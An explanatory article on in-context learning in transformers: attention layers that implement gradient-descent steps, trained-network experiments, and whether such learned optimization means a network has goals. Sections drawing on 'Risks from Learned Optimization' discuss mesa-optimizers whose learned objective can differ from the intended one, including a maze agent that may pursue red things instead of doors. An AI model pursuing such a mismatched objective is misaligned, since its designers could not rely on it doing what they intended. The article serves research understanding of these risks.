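# Learned optimization inside transformers and whether it amounts to having goals

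## What is in-context learning, and what would it mean for a network to contain an optimizer?

In-context learning is an improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from information in its input, with no change to the model itself. For example, a model that receives a few English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word in the list. Most of the models that do this today are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Researchers have found that part of this learning in small transformers works like gradient descent, the method developers use to train the network. This finding raises the question of whether training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer, and whether such a network would have goals.

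### Transformers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the base model), and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every vector. The network uses the last layer's output to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. To produce a whole sentence, the software picks a token from the prediction, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

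In-context learning takes place entirely in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes from each input, including the vectors just described. The network's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same whatever the input.

Within a layer, a small feed-forward network applies the same calculation to each token's vector separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. For every token $i$ the layer multiplies the token's vector by three weight matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query of one token with the keys of the others by a dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results), and uses the scores to mix the values:

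$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the output $o_i$. The layer then adds $o_i$ to the existing vector of token $i$. In models that predict the next token, a mask removes all later positions from the sum so that the network can't copy the answer.

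Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side. The base translation model of Vaswani and colleagues had two halves, an encoder and a decoder, with six layers each and eight heads in each attention layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI published three years later, has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). This stage now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is called a base model.

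Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers may train it further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) or reward some outputs and penalise others (reinforcement learning). The reward can come from human judgements or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is correct. The difference between pretraining and post-training matters for any question about goals, because most of the mathematical work on optimization inside transformers concerns networks that learned only to predict, whereas the assistants people use have also gone through post-training.

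### Gradient descent

A network with billions of weights needs a systematic way to decide which of them to raise and which to lower. Gradient descent starts from a loss, a single number that measures how bad the current predictions are. It then works out the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little while the others stayed put. The collection of these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the downhill direction:

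$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

$L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a model predicts $y = wx$, where $w$ is the only adjustable number, and has two examples in which $x = 1$ goes with $y = 3$ and $x = 2$ goes with $y = 6$. The right value of $w$ is 3. The loss is half the average squared error, and $w$ starts at 0. The loss there is 11.25 and its slope is −7.5, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the first step moves $w$ to 1.5. The loss is then about 2.8 and the slope −3.75, so the second step moves $w$ to 2.25. Every further step halves the remaining distance to 3.

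Large-scale training uses refinements of this method and estimates the slope from a small batch of data at a time, but the principle is the same. The arithmetic would also be the same if $w$ were a temporary quantity in a network's activations instead of one of its weights, and if the two examples were part of a prompt.

### Learning from the prompt

A few-shot prompt consists of some solved examples followed by an unsolved one. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical case: "hello->bonjour", "thank you->merci", and then "goodbye->". A capable model continues with the French for "goodbye". The examples indicate which task to do, and they affect the model only as part of the text it continues.

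The ability became famous with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it on more than two dozen language datasets under three conditions: an instruction with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), and as many examples as fitted into the model's input of 2,048 tokens, typically between 10 and 100 (few-shot). The weights did not change in any of them. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did. Even with examples, GPT-3 did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had already attempted tasks from the prompt alone, but it managed only 4% on one question-answering benchmark.

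The word "learning" can mislead, because a model given three French translations might be working out a rule that is new to it or recognizing a task it saw many times in pretraining. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this open and meant their terms to cover both. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use "in-context learning" when the model seems to learn a new task.

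Lampinen and colleagues instead define in-context learning broadly, as any case in which earlier context lowers the loss on later predictions in a way the model acquired through training. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," a model has to connect "it" with the trophy to identify what is too big. If the last word were "small," the model would have to choose the suitcase. They place this on the same spectrum as few-shot translation, though the two differ in degree and form. The broad definition fits an early measure of in-context learning, which was how much better a model predicts tokens late in a document than tokens near its start.

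The wide definition has the advantage of assuming nothing about the mechanism, which researchers disagree about. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory on large language models, lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain within a single theoretical framework.

### Learning on two levels

Brown and colleagues described two nested loops. The outer loop is pretraining, which adjusts the weights over an enormous number of sequences. The inner loop runs within the forward pass and adapts the predictions to one sequence. Changes to the weights persist and affect everything the model does afterwards, whereas adaptation to a prompt exists only in the activations, so a user who starts again with an empty input gets the same model as before.

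The two learning problems are especially clear in small experimental models. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on regression problems much like the example with $w$ above, but drew a new rule for each prompt. Ordinary training over many prompts found good weights for the transformer. The finished network could then learn the rule behind a particular prompt just by being run on that prompt.

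If the network does this by fitting something like $w$, its activations imply a temporary predictor, called here the in-context model. This model might be $y = 3x$ for one prompt and $y = -2x$ for the next, while every trained weight stays the same. A later paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), located the in-context model's temporary parameters in the transformer's short-term memory rather than in its learned parameters. It also found that networks could acquire the fitting procedure from next-token training alone.

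### What counts as an optimizer

The vocabulary for a learned process of this kind comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper about AI safety in general, written a year before GPT-3. The paper defines a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible weights and uses a loss to evaluate them. A planning program also meets it.

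Their other terms build on this one. A base optimizer is "an optimizer that searches through algorithms according to some objective"; in machine learning, this is the training process. A mesa-optimizer is "a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer". (They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because a mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer.) The mesa-objective is the criterion by which the mesa-optimizer chooses between possible outputs. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find, so the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans who sometimes decide against having children. "Inner objective" is a more neutral term for the quantity that a learned process reduces or increases, because one can use it before deciding whether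 the network qualifies as an optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for the network itself, when it implements an optimization algorithm. They rejected the idea of a small agent hidden among the layers, which the word "contains" can suggest.

They also insisted that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be inferred from its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because a human designer searched for a shape that would work, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. In their terms, the cap has a purpose, which is what it was optimized to do, but no goal, which would be something it optimizes for. They put ordinary image classifiers in the same category.

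This is one of several definitions of optimization. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the 2019 paper used a very mechanistic definition.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People often conflate three claims about a trained network, each of which needs its own evidence: that it carries out an optimization algorithm, that it is an optimizer, and that it has goals.

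A network carries out an optimization algorithm if its forward pass computes the algorithm's steps. For gradient descent, some quantity in the activations would have to represent $w$, and the layers would have to change it by the amount the formula gives, for a loss that depends on the examples in the prompt. Researchers can test for this by comparing the trained weights with weights worked out by hand, or by altering activations and seeing how the predictions change. Matching final answers are weaker evidence, because different algorithms can reach the same answer. In the example with two data points, a direct formula for the best-fitting line gives 3, and gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to 3 with enough steps.

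Calling the network an optimizer in the 2019 sense is a stronger claim. It requires a space of candidates, a search through that space, and an objective that the system explicitly represents, and whether a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps provides all three is debatable. Much of the technical literature does not address this difference. In the abstract of their 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues went directly from gradient descent in the forward pass to "mesa-optimizers", and *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) likewise describes a learned mesa-optimizer as a forward pass equivalent to optimizing an inner objective. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues said they chose the word to stress that the mechanism comes from training and is not inherent in the model. This is a reasonable technical usage, but readers may also associate the word with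 the 2019 paper's concerns about systems that competently pursue the wrong objective, which regression experiments do not test for.

Hubinger and colleagues used "goal" for whatever an optimizer optimizes for, so by their definition every optimizer has one, including a spreadsheet function that searches for the trend line with the smallest squared error on a set of sales figures. The sense that matters for safety is narrower. In that sense, a goal is a preference over states of the world that guides which actions a system takes. The spreadsheet function has no such preference, because it reduces the error on the figures it is given and does nothing to influence the sales themselves.

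Evidence for goals in the narrower sense would have to show what the inner objective refers to and whether it governs the choice of actions. Seeing what the system does when circumstances change would also help. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. Its behaviour in those mazes fits a goal of reaching doors and a goal of reaching red things equally well, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would tell them apart. In a footnote, they acknowledged that they had assumed internal search was enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and that it was unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them.

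## How can a layer of attention carry out a step of gradient descent?

In their 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that makes a forward pass through a simplified attention layer carry out a step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem. Their construction rewrites the gradient step as a change to the data, leaving the regression model's weights fixed.

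### Moving the targets instead of the weights

Suppose a prompt contains $N$ examples, each with an input $x_j$ and a target $y_j$, and the in-context model is $y = Wx$. If the inputs and targets are vectors, $W$ is a matrix; if they are single numbers, it is just a slope. The loss is again half the average squared error:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_j-y_j\rVert^2$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by

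$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(Wx_j-y_j)\,x_j^{\top}$$

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule $y = 2x$. If $W$ starts at 0, the slope of the loss is the average of −2 × 1 and −4 × 2, which is −5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step raises $W$ to 1.

Putting the new weight $W+\Delta W$ into the loss and regrouping the terms gives

$$L(W+\Delta W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_j-(y_j-\Delta W x_j)\rVert^2$$

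The right-hand side contains the old weight $W$ and a new set of targets. In the example, raising $W$ to 1 makes the two predictions 1 and 2, which are too low by 1 and 2. Leaving $W$ at 0 and lowering the targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2 produces the same errors. Lowering the targets suits a transformer, because a forward pass changes the tokens' vectors and not the weights.

The model must also answer a query, an input without a target. If the query's target slot starts at 0 and every step subtracts $\Delta W x$ from it, as it does for the examples, the slot ends up holding the negative of the prediction. For a query of 3, the first step takes the slot from 0 to −3, so the prediction after that step is 3.

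### The matrices

The construction assumes that each example arrives as one token, $e_j=(x_j, y_j)$, and that the query token is $(x, 0)$. It also drops the softmax, so that the raw dot products of queries and keys weight the values directly. This simplified layer is called linear self-attention. It updates token $i$ by

$$e_i\leftarrow e_i+P\sum_j v_j\,(k_j\cdot q_i)$$

where $P$ is the projection matrix, a fourth weight matrix that multiplies the result before the layer adds it to the token. The change that gradient descent requires in token $i$'s target slot, starting from an initial weight $W_0$, is

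$$-\Delta W x_i=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_j (W_0x_j-y_j)\,(x_j\cdot x_i)$$

The two formulas have the same shape. The query and the key should each pick out the input part of a token, the value should be the current error on an example, and the projection should supply the step size. von Oswald and colleagues get this with

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$$

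where $I$ is an identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. With $W_0=0$, the value of a token is simply its target with the sign reversed. The query 3 in the example has dot products of 3 and 6 with the two inputs, the values are −2 and −4, and $P$ is 0.2/2 = 0.1. The layer therefore adds 0.1 × (3 × (−2) + 6 × (−4)) = −3 to the query's target slot, as gradient descent requires. The same calculation lowers the other two targets by 1 and 2.

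One attention head is enough for all of this. The matrices are not unique, because the output depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Anyone comparing trained weights with the construction has to allow for this.

### Where the in-context model is

No token in this layer stores $W$. The weight change exists only as part of the calculation, and a regrouping makes it visible:

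$$P\sum_j v_j\,(k_j\cdot q_i)=\Big(P\sum_j v_jk_j^{\top}\Big)q_i$$

The matrix in brackets on the right depends on the prompt, and the layer applies it to each query. For the two example pairs, its only nonzero entry is 0.1 × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = −1, which is $-\Delta W$.

This reading of linear attention predates the work on in-context gradient descent. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to a type of network from the early 1990s in which one part, with slowly learned weights, generates the rapidly changing "fast weights" of another. The regrouping works only because linear attention has no softmax between the keys and the values.

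Fast weights alone don't amount to gradient descent on squared error, however. A review by Irie and Gershman (2025), *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, lists the local loss that each of several update rules reduces. The simplest rule, which adds the product of each value and key, reduces $-v\cdot Wk$. This loss keeps falling as the output moves further in the direction of the value, even after it overshoots. Starting from $W=0$, the first step on this loss is identical to the first step on squared error, but the second step differs. In the example, repeated steps on the simplest rule's loss would take $W$ to 1, 2, 3 and so on, past the right answer, while steps on squared error shrink as the error shrinks. The construction's steps shrink too, because its first layer has lowered the targets that the second layer uses.

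### Stacked layers as successive steps

A second layer with the same matrices receives the tokens (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, −3). It adds 0.1 × (3 × (−1) + 6 × (−2)) = −1.5 to the query's slot, which changes from −3 to −4.5.

| | Implied $W$ | First example | Second example | Query token | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 | 1.25 |
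| After layer 2 | 1.5 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 | 0.31 |

The right answer is 6, and each further layer would halve the remaining distance to it. A final matrix multiplies the query's slot by −1 to give the prediction.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any $L$, a network of $L$ linear attention layers with weights of this form computes exactly what $L$ steps of gradient descent from zero would give. In this version, each layer can also multiply the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. This preconditioning lets the algorithm take longer steps in some directions than in others, which helps when some inputs vary much more than others.

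The proof also needs a mask that keeps the query token out of the keys and values. The first layer would work without it, since the query's target slot contains 0 and contributes nothing. By the second layer the slot contains −3, and without the mask the network would use (3, −3) as a third training example. The prediction in the worked example would drop from 3 to 1.8 instead of rising to 4.5.

The matrices above leave the inputs unchanged. If the upper-left blocks of $W_V$ and $P$ have nonzero entries, the layer can also rescale the inputs as it takes its gradient step, so that later steps make faster progress. Von Oswald and colleagues called this variant GD++.

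### Joining inputs to their targets

Ordinary prompts present each input and its target as separate tokens, so the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) would arrive as four tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an earlier attention layer can pack each pair into one token.

Suppose every token includes a code for its position, a vector with a single 1 in a different place for each position. The layer can use these codes as keys and the code for the following position as each token's query. The dot product is then 1 for the next token and 0 for all the others, so the layer retrieves only the next token's contents. It writes them over the position code, which is no longer needed. If an input token held 1 and the target token after it held 2, the input token now holds (1, 2). A second head can set the separate target tokens to zero so that they don't affect the next layer.

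The copying step works with or without softmax, but softmax suits it well because it can put almost all the weight on a single token. In a model with a mask over later positions, each token has to copy from the one before it instead of the one after. The same copying step is the first layer of an induction head, another proposed mechanism for in-context learning.

Joining each input in the prompt to its target turns a sequence of separate values into a set of input-target pairs. The loss is then well defined, so the later layers have something to optimize.

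### Fitting curves

A linear in-context model can fit only straight lines and their equivalents in more dimensions. The feed-forward networks in a transformer, which papers usually call multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, can remove part of this restriction. If an MLP turns each input $x_j$ into a set of features $m(x_j)$ before the attention layer, the same construction takes a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_j\lVert W m(x_j)-y_j\rVert^2$$

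For instance, if $m(x)$ consists of $x$ and $x^2$, the in-context model can fit a parabola by weighting the two features. Its predictions curve with $x$, but the model is still linear in $W$. The features are fixed after training, so the forward pass fits only $W$. The model can't fit a curve that these features can't express, however many examples the prompt contains.

After one step from $W=0$, the prediction for a query $x$ is

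$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_j y_j\,\big(m(x_j)\cdot m(x)\big)$$

The layer's prediction is a sum of the known targets, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Statisticians have made predictions this way since the 1960s. They call it kernel smoothing and don't usually think of it as optimization. For a single layer, kernel smoothing and a step of gradient descent describe the same arithmetic. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that the smoothing description is too limited, because in a deeper network each layer can work on the errors that the previous layers left. The case for calling the process iterative optimization therefore depends on networks with several layers.

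### Predicting the next observation

The regression prompts above contain a deliberate set of examples and one query. Language models instead learn by next-token prediction, which researchers also call autoregressive training. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues adapted the construction to this case. Their sequences consist of observations $s_1, s_2, \dots$, which are vectors of numbers, not words. The in-context model, which they write as $\Phi$, predicts the next observation as $\Phi s_t$. At time $t$ the inner loss is

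$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\frac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

A sequence contains a dataset even if nobody wrote it as a list of examples, because each earlier observation is an input and the observation that followed it is the target. The sequence 1, 2, 4 yields the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the same two as before, and the query is now 4.

The tokens in this version have three parts, $[\Phi_0 s_t,\ s_t,\ s_{t-1}]$: an initial prediction, the current observation and the previous one. An earlier layer can supply the third part by joining tokens. The attention layer compares the current observation with the *previous*-observation part of every token, and its values contain the error of the initial model on what came next. One linear attention layer with suitable matrices then replaces the first part with

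$$\big(\Phi_0-\eta\nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\big)s_t$$

This is the prediction after one gradient step, and its sign does not need to be reversed. The loss here is a sum instead of an average, so a learning rate of 0.1 matches the earlier example. Starting from $\Phi_0=0$, the layer reaches $\Phi=1$ at the third position and predicts 4, whereas the doubling rule gives 8.

The layer takes this step at every position at once, and each position's dataset contains only the pairs so far. At the second position, the only pair is (1, 2), so a step there gives $\Phi=0.2$. This is a problem when layers are stacked, because a second step at the third position would need the errors that $\Phi=1$ makes on both pairs, but the second position used $\Phi=0.2$. Von Oswald and colleagues note that simply repeating the layer therefore gives a biased algorithm, which they expect to be slower than ordinary gradient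 descent with the same number of steps.

They proposed a different use for the extra layers, in which most of them prepare the input and only the last layer takes a gradient step, so the number of layers does not always equal the number of steps. In one dimension, the best-fitting $\Phi$ is the sum of input times target divided by the sum of squared inputs. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, this is 10/5 = 2. The network can apply the division to the query first, turning 4 into 4/5, and a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 then gives 10 × 4/5 = 8, the exact answer. Linear attention can't divide, but a series of layers can approximate the result through repeated multiplication and addition. For vectors, the division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix, and a small added term keeps the fitted weights from growing too large.

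### Restoring the softmax

The construction does not carry over directly to softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so the layer produces a weighted average of the values. In the worked example, an average of the targets 2 and 4 always lies between 2 and 4, however large the query is, but a linear model's prediction has to double when the query doubles.

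von Oswald and colleagues suggested an approximate repair with two heads. For a small score $a$, the exponential inside the softmax is close to $1+a$. The $a$ is the term that gradient descent needs, and the 1 is an unwanted offset. If a second head computes roughly $1-a$ and the layer subtracts it from the first, the offsets cancel and $2a$ is left. The approximation depends on small scores, and it assumes that the other weights can absorb the softmax's denominator.

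*Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025), a later paper, treats softmax attention as a different version of the algorithm. It studies classification, where the target is a category and the loss measures how much probability the model gave to the right one. It assumes that all input vectors have length one, so the exponential of a dot product depends only on the distance between two inputs and is largest when they coincide. With suitable weights, one softmax layer takes a gradient step on a model whose features are these similarities, which allows much more flexible boundaries between categories than a linear model does. The softmax denominator acts as a learning rate that becomes smaller when many examples lie close to the query, whereas ordinary gradient descent uses one learning rate for the whole dataset, regardless of the query. Each token still combines an input with its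 label.

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) constructs a network with several softmax layers for another classification method. Each layer takes a step proportional to the gradient divided by the loss. The tokens explicitly carry the in-context model's current parameters, so one could in principle read them after every layer. For linear regression, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) relates softmax attention on finite prompts to linear attention on infinitely long ones. These results make the missing softmax a less serious objection than it was in 2022, but they cover specific tasks, and their algorithms are not all the same.

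### From possible weights to trained ones

The original construction has other restrictions. It can't take more gradient steps than it has layers, so the two-layer network in the example stops at 4.5 even though its examples determine the answer 6. The learning rate and the number of examples are also part of the fixed matrix $P$. If every number in the example were ten times larger, with pairs (10, 20) and (20, 40), the right slope would still be 2, but the first layer would take $W$ from 0 to 100. The layer can't lower its learning rate, as a programmer running gradient descent could.

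The construction also proves only that suitable weights exist. A transformer can express many algorithms, and Ahn and colleagues treat which of them it learns as a separate question. The matrices above came from a derivation on paper, which doesn't guarantee that training on prediction errors would produce them.

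## Do small transformers learn to do this when they are trained?

In some cases they do. A single linear attention layer trained on regression problems learns almost exactly the weights of the construction. Deeper networks usually do better than plain gradient descent, and researchers disagree about which faster algorithm describes them best.

### Learning regression from examples

The earliest of these experiments looked mainly at the networks' predictions. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-2-style transformer, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, on numbers instead of text. Each prompt listed inputs of 20 numbers, each paired with a target computed by a linear rule. The rule's 20 weights were chosen at random for each prompt. Twenty such examples determine the rule exactly, so the standard least-squares formula then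 makes no error. The transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero would score about 1.

Memorization can't explain this. The network was trained on 32 million rules, but even the best of them would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. When Garg and colleagues trained the network on only 10,000 rules, it did about as well, although the best of those rules would have given an error of about 0.5. The network must have learned a procedure for working out the rule. We can't tell from these results which procedure it learned, because several give the same answer.

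*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) compared trained transformers with several textbook methods and found that the best match depended on the network's depth and the noise in the data. Deeper networks behaved like exact least squares, or like ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) when the targets were noisy. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, but still not a close match.

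They also trained probes, small models that read a particular quantity from a network's activations. Nonlinear probes could recover the in-context model's weights from the later layers, along with an intermediate quantity that regression algorithms compute. This is suggestive, but a probe can find information that the network never uses, and a nonlinear probe may do part of the calculation itself.

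### One linear layer

In their 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues could go further and compare the trained weights directly with those of their construction, because it needs only one layer. They trained a single linear self-attention layer on prompts with 10 examples, each given as one token containing 10 input numbers and a target. Every training step used new rules, and the only training signal was the error on the query.

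They compared the trained layer with a layer built by hand to take one step of gradient descent. They set the hand-built layer's only free setting, its learning rate, to the value that gave the lowest error over 10,000 tasks. They then ran both layers on 10,000 validation tasks and measured how far apart the predictions were.

They also compared sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when one entry of the query changes. A linear in-context model predicts $Wx$, so its sensitivities are the entries of $W$, and comparing them means comparing the two in-context models. Over five training runs with different random starting weights, both the predictions and the sensitivities agreed almost perfectly.

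This agreement is more informative than the match with least squares in the earlier experiments, because the trained layer and gradient descent agreed on answers that were still well off. Accurate algorithms agree with one another simply because they are all right. Ten noiseless examples determine a rule with ten weights, so an ideal method would make no error. But a short calculation from the input distribution shows that one step of gradient descent, even with the best learning rate, removes only about half of the squared error of always answering zero.

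Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. After they corrected for the arbitrary scaling between the two matrix products, the matrices looked the same by eye. They then averaged the two sets of weights, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the two original layers. Averaging two networks that solve a problem in unrelated ways would normally produce a network that performs badly. This is mechanistic evidence because it concerns how the layer computes its answer, not only what the answer is.

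The researchers also tested the trained layer on inputs unlike those in training by widening the range of the inputs, enlarging the rules' weights, and drawing inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The layer's error rose along with gradient descent's. Both had a step size suited to the training data, so they overshot when the inputs were larger.

They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had run only once per prompt in training. With full-size updates it soon diverged, and so did gradient descent with the same learning rate. When they scaled the updates down to 75% of their original size, both methods kept reducing the error over 50 repetitions.

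### Deeper networks and GD++

Networks with several linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues accounted for the difference with GD++, the variant in which each layer also rescales the inputs. If $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the prompt's inputs, GD++ changes every input by

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j$$

where $\gamma$ is one adjustable number. A network with a single layer gains nothing from this, because no later layer uses the rescaled inputs. That is why one layer matches plain gradient descent and a deeper network doesn't.

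The rescaling helps because gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The learning rate has to be small enough for the sharpest direction, which makes progress along the flattest ones very slow. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is called the condition number. GD++ lowers it by turning a curvature of $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which reduces large values much more than small ones.

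For prompts with 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues found curvatures between 0.097 and 7.7 across 10,000 tasks, a ratio of about 80. The two-layer network they trained on such prompts learned a $\gamma$ of 0.099. With these numbers, the formula gives new curvatures between about 0.095 and 1.5, so the ratio falls to about 16. They offered this as a heuristic explanation of why the network learns to rescale its inputs, and noted that it doesn't completely capture the tasks' statistics.

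The evidence for GD++ is strongest in networks that apply one layer repeatedly with the same weights. For the two-layer version, the researchers had to fit only a learning rate and $\gamma$. The trained network's predictions and sensitivities then matched those of GD++, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones again did not hurt performance.

Matching GD++ to a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer required fitting a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. The network's outputs then agreed almost perfectly with those of GD++ on tasks like those in training, but less well on tasks far from them. Averaging the network's weights with those of the construction raised the loss in most runs. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that scaling differences between layers caused this, and left a better correction to later work.

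One can object that this comparison was hard to fail. The researchers brought in GD++ because plain gradient descent fell short, and then adjusted ten numbers until it performed as well as the network. With ten numbers to adjust, some version of an algorithm is likely to come close. But ten is few compared with the number of weights in a five-layer network, and GD++ had to match the network's behaviour on thousands of tasks. The two-layer network also passed the stricter test on its weights with only two fitted numbers. It is fair to conclude that GD++ describes what the five-layer network computes, but it is less certain that the layers compute it in the way the construction does.

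### Softmax, separate tokens and curves

These networks were still far from ordinary transformers. When von Oswald and colleagues put the softmax back, a single attention head could no longer match one gradient step. Two heads came much closer. The unwanted entries in one head's weights were almost exact negatives of those in the other's, which is the cancellation that the two-head repair requires. The two-head layer still had difficulty reaching the loss of gradient descent. Adding layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token's vector, also made the results worse.

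In another experiment, inputs and targets arrived as separate tokens. A two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before its error dropped, the first layer's output became highly sensitive to the token that followed each input and stayed insensitive to the others, as would be expected if the first layer learned to copy each target next to its input and the second performed the gradient step. The researchers couldn't get the network to learn this with linear attention and had to use softmax in the first layer.

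The result also held for fitting curves. They gave the transformer 10 points from a sine wave with a random height and shift, and a feed-forward network transformed the points before one linear attention layer. For comparison, they trained a similar feed-forward network whose output was adjusted by one explicit gradient step. The two systems started from nearly the same curve and adapted it to the 10 points in nearly the same way. They compared the systems' outputs and sensitivities, because the feed-forward part has no hand-derived weights to compare with.

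For nonlinear problems, the closest equivalent of the original algorithm is functional gradient descent, which adjusts a prediction function instead of a short list of weights. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) credits Cheng and colleagues (2023) with showing that transformers can perform it. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh argued in 2025 that softmax transformers also learn the similarity-based version for classification.

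### Predicting the next observation

Training on regression prompts practically forces a network to learn regression. In a 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues instead trained networks only to predict the next observation in a sequence. Each sequence came from a simple dynamical system, which multiplied each state by a matrix $W^*$ and added a little random noise to produce the next state. Every sequence had a new $W^*$, so a network had to infer the matrix from the observations so far.

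After training, a single linear layer took one step of gradient descent on the inner loss in a "near-exact fashion", and its error fell with sequence length just as the construction's did. The researchers could fit its outputs perfectly once they allowed for a learned learning rate and a learned starting point $\Phi_0$.

Six-layer linear networks learned weight matrices made up mostly of blocks with one repeated value along the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced each block with its average value, which reduced each attention head from 3,200 numbers to 16. The simplified network reached the same loss, and averaging its weights with the trained ones barely worsened performance.

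This is mechanistic evidence that the network runs a short algorithm, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. The researchers called the compressed formula convoluted and said they couldn't connect it exactly to their multi-layer construction. They instead trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position they examined. They trained one set of probes to recover the next observation, and these became more accurate from layer to layer and as the sequence grew longer. This is consistent with gradual optimization, but also with almost any network that refines its prediction step by step.

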